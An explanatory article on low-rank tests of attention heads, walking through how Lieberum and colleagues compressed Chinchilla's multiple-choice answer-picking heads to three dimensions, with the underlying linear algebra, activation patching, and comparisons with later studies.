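# Low-rank tests of attention heads: compressing queries, keys and values to learn what a head does

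## What does an attention head compute, and what is compressed?

An attention head is a small component of a language model that works with vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long. A low-rank test keeps only a few directions in those vectors and checks whether the model still does a given task as well as before. If it does, the experimenter then tries to find out what information the remaining directions carry. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied it to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. For the heads that pick out the right letter in multiple-choice questions, three of the 128 dimensions were enough, though the group could explain only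 part of what those three encoded.

### One head, step by step

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Information moves between positions only in the attention layers. Each attention layer has multiple attention heads (64 in each of Chinchilla's 80 layers), which run in parallel and independently add their outputs to the stream.

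*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes the computation inside an attention head. Here x_i is the residual stream at position i.

1. Three learned matrices turn the stream at each position into three much shorter vectors: a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. The query represents what a position looks for, the key what it offers for matching, and the value what it passes on if another position attends to it. Their common length is the head dimension.
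2. The head takes the dot product of q_i with the key of every position j up to and including i. These numbers are the attention scores. Later positions are off limits, since the model has to predict text from left to right.
3. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which gives positive attention weights A_ij that sum to one.
4. The head averages the values with those weights: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
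5. An output matrix W_O stretches r_i back to the length of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at position i.

Vaswani and colleagues also divide each score by the square root of the head dimension before the softmax. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of their dot product equals the head dimension, so scores tend to be larger in heads with more dimensions. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish. Their model had a 512-dimensional residual stream and eight 64-dimensional heads per layer. In later models, the head dimension is often a smaller fraction of the residual stream dimension. Elhage and colleagues put it at between a tenth and a hundredth.

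### Matching and copying

The head's four matrices matter only in pairs. Substituting the definitions into the score gives

q_i · k_j = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j,

so which tokens match depends on the product W_Qᵀ W_K and on nothing else about the two matrices. The same substitution in the last two steps shows that the head adds Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j to the stream. What the head copies, once the weights are fixed, depends only on W_O W_V. A researcher can therefore compress the matching and leave the copying alone, or the reverse.

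Both products are square matrices as wide as the residual stream, but their rank, the number of independent directions they can act on, is at most the head dimension, because everything passes through a query, key or value of that length. In the 2017 model, each product was a 512-by-512 matrix of rank at most 64. Every head is therefore low-rank by construction, and the tests check whether it can work with an even lower rank.

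The algebra is more complicated in some models. When queries and keys have constant offsets (biases), *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) appends a 1 to the input and folds the offsets into one larger query-key matrix. When a model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens sits between W_Qᵀ and W_K, so each distance has its own product. Researchers still usually study the product. For example, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) treats the query-key matrix as a unit and splits it into interactions between rank-one pieces.

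If all queries and keys are rotated by the same rotation, every dot product between them stays the same. No single coordinate of a query therefore has meaning in itself, and a researcher cannot interpret the 128 coordinates one by one. The meaningful directions, if there are any, may lie at any angle to the coordinate axes, so the researcher needs a procedure to find them.

### Projection, singular values and explained variance

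Projecting a vector onto a subspace keeps the part that lies in the subspace and removes the part perpendicular to it. If the columns of a matrix B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection of a key k is BBᵀk, where Bᵀ computes the key's coordinates along those columns and B turns the coordinates back into a vector with as many entries as k. If B has three columns, the projection of a 128-dimensional key still has 128 entries, but three coordinates determine all of them.

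The standard way to choose the directions is singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes any matrix M as a sum of rank-one pieces,

M = σ₁u₁w₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂w₂ᵀ + …,

in which the u's are perpendicular directions of length one, the w's likewise, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the strength of each piece. Keeping the first r pieces yields the closest matrix of rank r, measured by squared error. When M is a stack of queries or keys with their average subtracted, the squared singular values are proportional to the spread of the data along each direction. The explained variance of the first r directions is their share of the total, (σ₁² + … + σ_r²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

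A two-dimensional head is enough to show how compression can succeed or fail. Suppose the query is (2, 1), the two keys are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and there is no scaling factor. The scores are 4 and 2, so the softmax puts 0.88 of the attention on the first key. The table shows the results of keeping only one direction.

| Direction kept | Scores | Attention on first key | Share of the keys' variance |
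|---|---|---|---|
| Both axes (no compression) | 4 and 2 | 0.88 | 100% |
| First axis | 4 and 0 | 0.98 | 50% |
| Second axis | 0 and 2 | 0.12 | 50% |
| Diagonal (1, −1)/√2 | 1 and −1 | 0.88 | 100% |

Keeping only the first axis leaves the head attending more to the same key, but exaggerates the difference. Keeping only the second makes it attend more to the other key, even though both axes explain the same share of the variance. Variance measures how much the keys vary along an axis, and may be a poor guide to how much the head uses that axis. Keeping only the diagonal, the line along which the two keys differ, reproduces the original attention exactly, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores and the difference is still 2. SVD on the centred keys would find this line. Two keys always differ along a single line, however many dimensions they have, so a low-rank test may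 find a low rank partly because the task offers few things to choose between.

### Weights or activations

"Compressing a head" can mean compressing its weights or its activations. To compress the weights, one takes the SVD of W_Qᵀ W_K or W_O W_V and drops some of the components, which changes what the head does on every possible input. Ahmad and colleagues start from the weights in this way, but use a particular task to learn which components to keep. To compress the activations, one works with the queries, keys and values that arise on some set of inputs. Lieberum and colleagues collected theirs from 1,024 multiple-choice prompts, taking keys and values only at the answer labels and queries only at the final token. They left the heads unchanged at all other positions, where the approximation might not hold. *AttSVD* (2026), a method for saving memory, goes further and fits a separate subspace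 to the queries and keys of each prompt.

A head's activations can have a much lower rank than its weights. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) examined heads that attend mainly to tokens a fixed distance back, and found that their queries and keys were nearly rank one, while the weight matrices and the vectors going into them had much higher rank. The low rank came from how the input vectors aligned with the weights. In the first layer, the token encodings line up with almost one-dimensional subspaces of W_Q and W_K. A small subspace found in activations therefore depends on the inputs as well as the head, and the same weights may well produce queries and keys in other directions on different text.

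### Activation patching, direct and total effects

To test whether a compressed vector still has the same effect, the experimenter has to put it back into a running model, usually by activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the technique with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the first prompt and stores its internal activations, runs the second as a baseline, and then reruns the second with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the first. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the substituted activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

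The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model stores the language of the text, but might not locate its knowledge of landmarks. The direction of the patch also matters. Patching activations from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the opposite direction tests whether they are necessary. If an output requires two heads at once, restoring either head alone does nothing, but damaging either one spoils the output, so only the second kind of experiment would find them. Lieberum and colleagues patched in the restoring direction, so their compression results concern sufficiency.

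A patched head's direct effect is the change that its own contribution to the residual stream makes to the logits, the model's final scores for each possible next token. Its total effect also includes changes that occur because later components read the altered stream. To isolate the head's direct effect on a later component, the experimenter subtracts the head's original output from that component's input and adds the substitute, leaving every other component's input unchanged. The direct and total effects can differ widely because some models contain backup heads that become active when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that such backups replaced about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. A head with a large direct effect can therefore seem much less important if the experimenter removes it and looks only at the final output.

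### What "without loss" means

Suppose that in the two-dimensional head described earlier, the first key belongs to the right answer and the model's probability for that answer equals the attention weight. Keeping only the first axis leaves accuracy unchanged, because the right answer has the highest probability either way. The loss (the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability) falls from 0.13 to 0.02, so the compressed head does better than the original on that measure. But the attention pattern has changed by a tenth. Saying that this compression was "without loss" therefore means little unless the measure is named.

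Each common measure has a weakness. Accuracy misses changes too small to alter the top answer. Probability exaggerates some changes and understates others. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, adding 2 to an answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They trust the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one most, but that difference can also grow because the patch lowers the wrong answer's logit. Ahmad and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the whole output distribution changes and counts any change as an error, including improvements. This stricter standard is arguably the right one when the aim is to explain what the original head does, because a compressed head that outperforms the original is doing something different.

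The comparison also needs a baseline. Moving queries and keys from one prompt into another disturbs the model even when they are uncompressed, and patching only a few heads leaves the rest of the network working on the old prompt. Comparing the result with an untouched model would wrongly attribute these effects to compression. Lieberum and colleagues therefore ran the same patch twice, once with the full vectors (the full-rank control) and once with their three-dimensional versions. The difference between the two runs measures the effect of compression. Even if there is no difference, that result applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

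### Why a small subspace might be readable

An attention score is a single number. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) observes that this number does not show how the two tokens interacted to produce it. A high score might come from a match in grammatical role, topic or position in a list, or from several of these added together. It is hard to tell which by looking at the 128 coordinates of a query or key, because they have no preferred axes. If queries and keys are compressed to three dimensions, a researcher can plot them all, see which ones cluster, then change the prompt and watch where the points move. Lieberum and colleagues hoped to use this approach to rewrite a head as a few lines of pseudocode, with a descriptive name for what the query, the keys and the values each hold.

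A low-rank patch that matches its full-rank control is good evidence that the directions it keeps carry what the head needs for the task. The experiments above support that conclusion, but not the separate hypothesis that those directions represent, say, "position in a list". Three directions can hold a mixture of several features, or a feature that coincides with the proposed one on every prompt in the dataset but differs from it on other prompts.

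## How were Chinchilla's answer-picking heads reduced to three dimensions?

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must work out which answer is right and then give the matching letter. Lieberum and colleagues set out to explain only the second step. They compared three models of the Chinchilla family on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of roughly 16,000 exam-style questions on academic and professional subjects. When they scored the models by letter, the 70-billion-parameter model got 68 per cent right, the 7-billion model 26 per cent and the 1-billion model 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. When they scored by the text of the answer, the 7-billion model rose to 32 per cent, so it apparently had some of the knowledge but could not turn it into a letter.

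In a synthetic test that required no factual knowledge, the models had to pick which of four options was identical to a given token. Again, only the largest model beat chance. The smaller ones spread their probability evenly over A, B, C and D, so they followed the format but couldn't identify the correct option. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the skill appears only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because the task is hard for a neural network to learn.

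The internal analysis used six MMLU topics on which the 70-billion-parameter model did especially well. Each prompt named the topic, asked the question, listed the options on lines starting with (A) to (D), and ended with "Answer: (". Without the open bracket, the model would have split its prediction among several nearly identical tokens for the same letter.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Chinchilla, gives the width of the model's residual stream as 8,192. Each head's queries and keys have 128 numbers, so they are already 64 times shorter than the vectors the head reads.

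### Finding the heads

Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer that process each token position separately). To find the ones that matter, Lieberum and colleagues measured the direct effect of every component on the answer. The model's last step divides the residual stream by its root mean square (RMS) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix W_U, which turns it into logits. With the RMS held fixed, each component's share of the logits is simply

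Δ = W_U f(p) / RMS,

where f(p) is the component's output at the last token of prompt p. They then subtracted the average of the four logits for A, B, C and D. What remains is how far the component favours the right letter over the other three. A component that raises all four letters equally scores zero, so this measure cannot detect the parts of the model that establish that a letter is due at all. Lieberum and colleagues came across several of those while exploring and left them aside.

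Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) made up 80 per cent of the summed positive direct effect. The sum leaves out the components that consistently lower the right letter's logit. Patching all 45 from one prompt into another with a different right answer recovered most of the model's accuracy and loss on the new answer.

When Lieberum and colleagues patched the 45 components one at a time, a component's total effect was only loosely related to its direct effect. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, possibly because later components compensate. On prompts where B was correct, almost all 45 had a negative total effect, which the researchers could not explain. They had considered using total effects to weed out false positives but gave up the idea, so the list of 45 rests on direct effects and the one joint patching test.

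They sorted the 32 heads by the positions each one attends to. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, because attention to a position with a tiny value vector adds almost nothing to the head's output. Some heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right. Others spread their attention over all four labels. A late group attends to the last few tokens and may amplify information already there. The correct-letter heads attend from the last token to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's logit. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) describes similar heads in other models as "select-and-copy" heads. When nearly all of such a head's attention falls on one position, its output is close to a copy of that position's value vector.

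The boundaries between these groups are blurred. Lieberum and colleagues focused on the correct-letter heads because those heads seemed central to a method that works whichever answer is right. One of them, head 62 in layer 40 (L40 H62), has the largest direct effect of any head in the model.

### From the answer's text to its letter

The correct-letter heads attend to the labels, which come before the text they label, as in "(B) people came to believe more in science". A transformer can only pass information forwards, so the residual stream at B cannot contain anything about whether B's text is right, though it could contain information about whether A's text is. Some other part of the model must therefore find the right answer and pass the result to the last token, where these heads form their queries.

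To find which earlier components influence the correct-letter heads, Lieberum and colleagues took each component's output at the last token, patched it only into the input of those heads, and observed how their attention changed. Six heads had the strongest effects. Three of these (L19 H51, L24 H18 and L26 H20), which they call content gatherers, attend to the final tokens of the right answer's text and sometimes divide their attention between two answers. L24 H18 had the clearest and most consistent influence. When single components were patched earlier, it had a small direct effect but a very large total effect, as one would expect of a head that acts through other heads.

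The values come from a diffuse set of MLPs, mostly after layer 15, that write the identity of each letter into the residual stream at its label. These MLPs behave the same way whichever answer is correct, so the choice of answer is encoded in the query rather than the value. Lieberum and colleagues did not establish how the keys arise or how the content gatherers recognise the right text.

Later work on smaller models supports this division of labour. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained linear classifiers on the residual streams of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, then shuffled the labels while leaving the answer texts in order. Just after the last option, the classifiers could tell from the middle layers which text the model had chosen, but they could identify its letter only from later layers, close to the point where the model has to produce it.

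### Splitting queries and keys into means and deltas

With one query and four label keys per prompt, the 1,024 prompts gave Lieberum and colleagues 1,024 queries and 4,096 keys for each correct-letter head. They wrote each query and key as an average over the dataset plus whatever was particular to the case:

q = q_μ + q_δ and k = k_μ + k_δ.

The μ parts are the means, and the δ parts are the query delta and the key delta. Multiplying out the attention score gives four terms:

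q · k = q_μ · k_μ + q_δ · k_μ + q_μ · k_δ + q_δ · k_δ.

| Term | Does it differ between the four labels of a prompt? | Can it favour the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| q_μ · k_μ | No | No |
| q_δ · k_μ | No | No, it shifts all four scores equally |
| q_μ · k_δ | Yes | Only if the keys themselves mark the right answer |
| q_δ · k_δ | Yes | Yes |

The two terms that contain k_μ add the same amount to every label's score. They can affect how much attention the labels get compared with the rest of the prompt, but not how that attention is distributed among the labels.

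The term q_μ · k_δ uses the mean query, which is the same on every prompt, so the term could pick out the right answer only if the right label's key were recognisably different from the other three. Causal masking makes that difficult but not impossible. The key at D, for example, could encode that A, B and C were all wrong. A head could then use one fixed query to match whichever key is marked as correct.

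Lieberum and colleagues measured all four terms on 256 prompts for each correct letter. In every correct-letter head, only q_δ · k_δ carried significant information about which answer was right. They suggest that the mean query separates labels from all other tokens, since these heads attend almost only to labels. The choice among the labels depends on how the query changes from prompt to prompt.

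### Choosing three directions

Since only the deltas mattered for the choice, the researchers pooled each head's query deltas and key deltas and ran a singular value decomposition on the combined set. This yields one subspace for both, so queries and keys can be plotted together. Each prompt supplies four keys and one query, so the keys probably influenced the top directions more, unless the query deltas were much longer.

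For every correct-letter head, the curve of explained variance bent sharply at three components. Three directions captured roughly 65 to 80 per cent of the variance in the queries and keys. Lieberum and colleagues treated the values separately, without subtracting their mean, and found that three directions captured 80 to 90 per cent of the total. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, because if the average value vector is long, one direction can capture much of the total by pointing along it.

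They claim a lossless reduction of queries and keys only "after taking into account the query and key means", so the compressed head consists of three varying coordinates plus two fixed vectors. Projecting the raw queries and keys onto the same three directions could remove most of the mean query, and with it whatever separates labels from other tokens.

Between a fifth and a third of the query-key variance lies outside the three directions. That variance could be noise or something the heads use, and the only way to find out is to test it in the running model. In the last layers of the models that Wong and colleagues studied, for example, classifiers could still detect whether an option was correct, even though the directions of greatest variance no longer showed it clearly.

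### Two checks on the compressed heads

Lieberum and colleagues first replaced the queries, keys and values of the correct-letter heads with three-dimensional versions and recomputed each head's direct effect on the logits. They found no substantial difference from the effects computed with the full vectors.

This check leaves out everything that happens in later layers, so they also measured the total effect, using two prompts with independently drawn questions. They patched into one prompt, the host, and took the new answer from the other, the donor.

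1. They ran the donor and took the correct-letter heads' query at the last token and their keys at the four labels.
2. They reduced these vectors to three dimensions.
3. They put them into the corresponding positions of the host and computed the attention pattern that resulted.
4. They patched that pattern into the host at the last token only, and let the rest of the model run on.
5. They measured the loss on the donor's right answer.

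They then repeated the procedure without the reduction, as the full-rank control. The compressed and uncompressed versions had the same effect on the loss.

They patched only the positions used to find the subspace. If they had compressed the head at every position, a bad result might have meant only that the three directions fail on text they weren't fitted to.

This test used the host prompt's own values, uncompressed. The host's values work because both prompts use the same four labels. If the donor's answer is C, the patched attention moves to the host's label C, where the value already carries the letter C. The values were left uncompressed to allow a comparison with later experiments on altered labels. There is no reason to expect a value subspace fitted to the letters A to D to contain directions for other symbols, and low-rank values did perform poorly on altered labels. As a result,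 the three-dimensional values passed only the direct-effect check.

The control is also a limited baseline. This time Lieberum and colleagues patched only the correct-letter heads, and even with full-rank vectors the model did worse on the donor's answer than when they had patched all 45 components. The result therefore shows that compression preserves the part of the behaviour that these heads can restore by themselves. Lieberum and colleagues call the reduction lossless in the paper. Nanda, a co-author, wrote more cautiously in a post about the paper that the team could compress the queries and keys "near loss-lessly", which seems closer to what an experiment of this kind can establish.

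### Four keys at the corners of a tetrahedron

With three coordinates, Lieberum and colleagues could plot the deltas of L40 H62. The keys formed four tight clusters, one for each letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries grouped by correct answer, and each group pointed in the same direction as the keys for that letter.

In an idealised version of this geometry, the four key deltas point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron centred on zero, and the query delta points exactly at one of them. Unit vectors towards any two corners have a dot product of −1/3, so if the matching label scores 3, each of the others scores −1. The softmax then gives the matching label 95 per cent of the attention that goes to labels. Turning the query delta towards another corner moves the attention to that corner's label without any change to the keys.

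In the real heads, the queries were much more scattered than the keys. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that the keys are the same whichever answer is right, while the scatter in the queries reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer. That would fit with the content gatherers sometimes splitting their attention between two answers, though nobody tested the link. Lieberum and colleagues also compared the average query and key directions for the different letters, and in every correct-letter head at least two of these directions overlapped significantly.

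### How much of "three" comes from having four answers?

Lieberum and colleagues do not discuss whether three dimensions are enough because of the heads or because of the questions. The following argument is not theirs, but it uses only their set-up and some linear algebra.

If we average the keys at each of the four labels and subtract the overall mean, the results span at most three dimensions, however many dimensions the head has. Every prompt contributes one key per label, so the four centred averages d_A, d_B, d_C and d_D add up to zero, and any three determine the fourth (d_D = −d_A − d_B − d_C). In general, the centred averages of C groups span at most C − 1 dimensions. The same holds for queries grouped by the right answer. We should therefore expect the variance curve to bend at three for any head whose keys differ mainly by label. The tetrahedron is not very surprising either, because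 four clusters that do not lie in one plane always form some tetrahedron.

In principle, a head needs only two dimensions to match a varying query to any of four labels. If the four key deltas sat at the corners of a square, a query of the same length pointing at one corner would give scores of 3, 0, 0 and −3, and the right label would still receive 91 per cent of the attention. One dimension would not be enough, because with four points on a line the highest score always goes to one of the two ends. The averages can span at most three dimensions. Lieberum and colleagues chose three from the variance curve, and their patching results show that three are enough but do not show whether two would be.

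Within a single prompt, reducing the keys to three dimensions is also almost guaranteed to lose nothing. The four labels' keys differ from one another along at most three directions, so some three dimensions always preserve every difference between the labels' scores. In the same way, keeping only the diagonal in the two-dimensional example left the attention unchanged. Those directions could change with every question, but in Chinchilla a single set of three per head worked for all questions, which means that the keys at the labels change little from one question to the next.

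The arithmetic also does not guarantee that queries and keys share the same three dimensions. They must overlap somewhat, because a query delta with no component along the differences between the keys would score all four labels equally. But the query averages and the key averages could each have spanned a different three-dimensional space, for up to six dimensions in total. If most of the variation in the queries had been in directions the keys do not use, the pooled SVD might well have kept those directions and dropped the useful ones. The sharp bend at three and the alignment of each group of queries with its matching keys are evidence that this did not happen.

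The variance outside the three directions could also have affected the head's attention, because the bound applies only to the averages of the clusters and not to the scatter of individual vectors around them. For example, a key might have varied with the wording of its question in a way that changed where the head attended. The comparison with the full-rank control is the evidence against this and the most informative part of the result.

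The bound is looser for the values, because Lieberum and colleagues did not centre them and four uncentred averages can span four dimensions. The finding that three directions preserved the direct effect is therefore slightly more informative for the values than for the queries and keys.

### Four-option heads in other models

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check whether the three dimensions came only from having four answers. If they did, any head should look much the same on four-option questions. The study tested four models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3) on questions that the models answered correctly until a persuasive passage argued for a wrong option. In each model, one or two "decision heads" had an outsized influence on the switch. Their outputs formed four clusters in three dimensions, one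 per option, and successful persuasion moved the output from one cluster to another. Heads sampled from other depths of the same models had much weaker clusters, so having four answers limits how many dimensions the clusters can fill but does not produce strong clusters in every head.

The explained variance did not always drop sharply after the third component, either. In Llama's decision head, on factual questions, the third component explained 19.6 per cent of the variance and the fourth only 1.9 per cent. In OLMo's decision head, on a task of choosing the best of four web pages, the third explained 10.1 per cent and the fourth 9.0 per cent.

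Sun and colleagues also tested the discarded part directly. They patched a head's output from the unpersuaded run into the persuaded run, first in full, then only within the three dimensions, then only in the remainder. The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, in the probability of the right answer on the factual questions.

| Model | Full output | Three dimensions | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
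| Llama 3 8B | +47.4 | +50.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +65.9 | +80.0 | −0.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +36.4 | +33.8 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3 4B (two heads together) | +79.7 | +81.7 | +0.3 |

The remainder has almost no effect by itself. In Gemma, however, the three dimensions alone restored 14 points more than the whole output did. Adding the remainder back lowered the gain, so it probably interacts with the three dimensions or with later layers. Gemma's compression was not lossless by the strict standard, which counts any change as an error.

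These heads attend mainly to the line break that ends each option, not to its label, so they are more like Chinchilla's content gatherers than its correct-letter heads. Sun and colleagues warn against equating the heads' three dimensions, which describe what the head copies, with Chinchilla's tetrahedron, which describes how queries match keys. They add that keys at the labels may show strong structure simply because A, B, C and D are different tokens.

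The decision heads needed fewer dimensions to match queries with keys. Sun and colleagues approximated the heads' attention scores with one direction for the query and one for the key. On held-out prompts, the approximation agreed with the original head on 64 to 83 per cent of the three most-attended tokens. The query's component was positive on every prompt, so to a first approximation it only sharpened or flattened the attention, and the keys alone determined which option received the most attention.

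The position of the keys probably explains the difference. A line break comes after the option's text, so its key can encode how well that option fits, and the head can use nearly the same query every time. A label comes before its text, so in Chinchilla the query has to specify which label to read. With eight options instead of four, one score per option would still be enough for a decision head, but the label keys of a correct-letter head could span up to seven dimensions.

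## What do those three dimensions represent?

To choose a label, a correct-letter head's query has to single out one of four keys, and on ordinary prompts it could do so in several ways. The second label is always B, so a query that means "second item in the list" and a query that means "the line labelled B" would select the same token on every ordinary prompt. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list". They tested this by altering the prompts so that the competing descriptions would no longer select the same token.

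### Five altered prompts

For each alteration, they repeated the donor-and-host patching experiment with both the full and the three-dimensional vectors. They compared the results with the unpatched model's loss on the donor's own answer and its loss when they scored the same run against the host's answer. The patched loss should be close to the first if the patch transfers the whole answer, and close to the second if it transfers nothing.

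| Alteration | Example | Result with compressed heads |
|---|---|---|
| Other separators | Periods or semicolons instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| No introduction | Without the opening sentence that names the topic | No significant difference |
| Random capitals | O, E, B, P | Recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| Capitals in alphabetical order | M, N, O, P | No separate figure in the text |
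| Numbers | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The model itself did poorly, and these heads contributed little |

The first two results show that the subspace does not depend on the exact layout of the question. But they only weakly test the list hypothesis, because the labels were still A to D, and a subspace that encoded only the letters would have passed as well. Lieberum and colleagues also found largely the same components at work on their synthetic questions, including the same correct-letter heads, but this check is similarly weak because those questions used the same labels.

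The researchers conclude from the result for random capitals that part of the subspace generalises to other letters and part is specific to A, B, C and D. The choice of letters would make no difference if the three dimensions held only the place in the list. If they held only the identities of A to D, the heads would have had almost no useful information for O, E, B and P, and the B in third place would have pointed to the wrong item.

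Labels such as M, N, O and P are a useful intermediate case because the letters are new but their order is familiar. If the heads did clearly better on these than on random letters, the three dimensions would probably reflect alphabetical order as well as place in the list. Combining the results for the two kinds of label would hide that difference.

The number test is the hardest to interpret because several things changed at once. Chinchilla's tokenizer merges "(1)" into a single token, so the researchers had to write the labels as "1:" and replace the ending "Answer: (" with "The correct number is number". The model also spread its prediction over several forms of the answer, such as "1", "1:" and "one", so they added up the probabilities. Even without patching, the model did badly. In informal checks, the values at the number labels looked intact but the heads barely attended to them,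 so the heads seem to have failed at matching rather than copying. A patch therefore had little performance to restore, which makes the result weak evidence about what the three dimensions encode. The poor performance does count against the idea that these heads can pick an item from any kind of list.

### Same direction, shorter vectors

To see how the altered labels fail, Lieberum and colleagues compared the altered queries and keys with the key clusters from ordinary prompts. They matched labels by position in the list, so they compared the key at E, the second label in O, E, B, P, with the cluster for B. For each query delta and key delta, they measured its angle to the centre of the matching cluster and the length of its projection onto that direction.

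In L40 H62, the angles changed much less than the lengths. The altered keys usually pointed in almost the same direction as the originals. The queries matched less closely, but most had a cosine similarity above 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The projections were longest for ordinary prompts, other separators and prompts without the introduction, shorter for random letters, and shortest for numbers. The altered vectors had therefore moved towards the average query or key.

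A cosine of 0.6, or an angle of 53 degrees, is just high enough to match a query to the right corner of an ideal tetrahedron. A query halfway between two corners has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so any query with a higher cosine to its own corner is closer to that corner than to the other three. If the real keys had this arrangement, most altered queries would still give the right label the highest score.

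But the key with the highest score does not necessarily get most of the attention. A score is proportional to the lengths of the query and the key, and the softmax turns small differences between scores into small differences in attention. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the four key deltas are vectors of length 1 that point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query delta has length 6 and points to one of those corners.

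| Query length | Key length | Score of right label | Score of each other label | Attention on right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 | −2 | over 0.99 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.35 |

Halving the length of one of the vectors lowers the attention on the right label only a little. Halving both divides every score by four, and the attention drops to 0.71. With both at a quarter of their original length, it is 0.35, not far above the 0.25 that each label would get if the head had no preference. The right label still has the highest score in every row, so accuracy could stay perfect while the loss climbs. In a real head, attention is also spread over every other token in the prompt, so lower scores could reduce the total attention on the labels. That may be part of what happened with the number labels.

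Real heads also don't fit the tetrahedron exactly. In every correct-letter head, the average vectors for at least two letters overlap significantly, which makes shrinking more harmful. Suppose the four keys still have length 1 and average to zero, but the keys at A and B have a cosine of 0.5. A query of length 6 pointing at A then scores 6 on A, 3 on B and −4.5 on each of C and D, so A gets 0.95 of the attention. Halving the lengths of the query and the keys reduces A's share to 0.62, and most of the rest goes to B. Such a head would tend to confuse particular pairs of letters on unfamiliar labels, though other heads that separate those pairs could make up for it.

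### Position in the text, or identity of the letter?

Lieberum and colleagues also considered whether the query holds a position in the text, such as "token 110", and each key holds its own position. They partly ruled this out with two arguments. The donor and host prompts had different lengths, so their labels were at different positions, yet the patch still worked. And if the keys held positions, they would not form such tight clusters across questions of different lengths.

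The second argument seems stronger, because the tight clusters are more direct evidence that the keys hardly depend on position in the text. The patch moved the query and the label keys together from the same donor, so a shared position code could have survived the move, although it would have had to compete with the host token actually at position 110. Neither argument concerns order within the list, so neither counts against the original hypothesis.

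The drop with random letters suggests that the three dimensions partly represent letter identity, but there are at least two ways to explain it. The subspace could contain the sum of two features, one for place in the list and one for the letter, and the letter feature would be missing for new letters. Or it could contain a single list-position feature that the model computes less strongly for unfamiliar labels. Lieberum and colleagues also raise this second explanation, since the model has probably seen far fewer lists labelled X, P, B, G than lists labelled A, B, C, D. Shorter vectors in roughly the right direction are compatible with both explanations.

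Shuffling the familiar letters would be a sharper test. Suppose the labels run B, A, C, D. The key at the first label should fall in the original cluster for A if the keys encode place in the list, in the cluster for B if they encode the letter, and halfway between if they encode an equal mixture. Nanda mentions shuffling A to D as a way to track the "line labelled B" feature, but the paper doesn't list it among its five alterations.

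Wong and colleagues ran a similar test on two other models, using the whole residual stream at the label tokens instead of a head's keys. They plotted the two main directions of variation, then shuffled the labels and plotted them again. In Llama-3.2-3B, the arrangement mostly followed the order of the options. In Qwen3-8B, it changed substantially, which suggests that the model mixes list order with the alphabetical order of the labels. The answer may therefore differ between models.

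Their plots also showed a third feature, whether the previous option was correct, which separated the points within each label's cluster most clearly in the middle layers. The first option, which has no predecessor, stood apart from the others in both models. If Chinchilla's label keys carry similar information, they vary slightly depending on which answer is right, whereas Lieberum and colleagues speculated that they stay the same. Lieberum and colleagues do name one head outside the correct-letter group (L30 H45) that may work this way, by giving a label more attention the more wrong answers come before it and none once the right answer has appeared.

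The discussion under Nanda's post gives a reason to expect a mixture. If "nth item in the list", "labelled A" and "has two incorrect answers before it" all help to find the right label, there is no reason for a model to use only one of them. Training may also not separate them. If the second option in the training data is always B, looking for B and looking for the second option work equally well, and only training on lists with varied labels would reward a model for distinguishing them.

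### Why compressed values fail on new labels

The three-dimensional values, which did poorly on altered labels in general, failed completely on numbers. Lieberum and colleagues think this is because the values encode the identity of the token.

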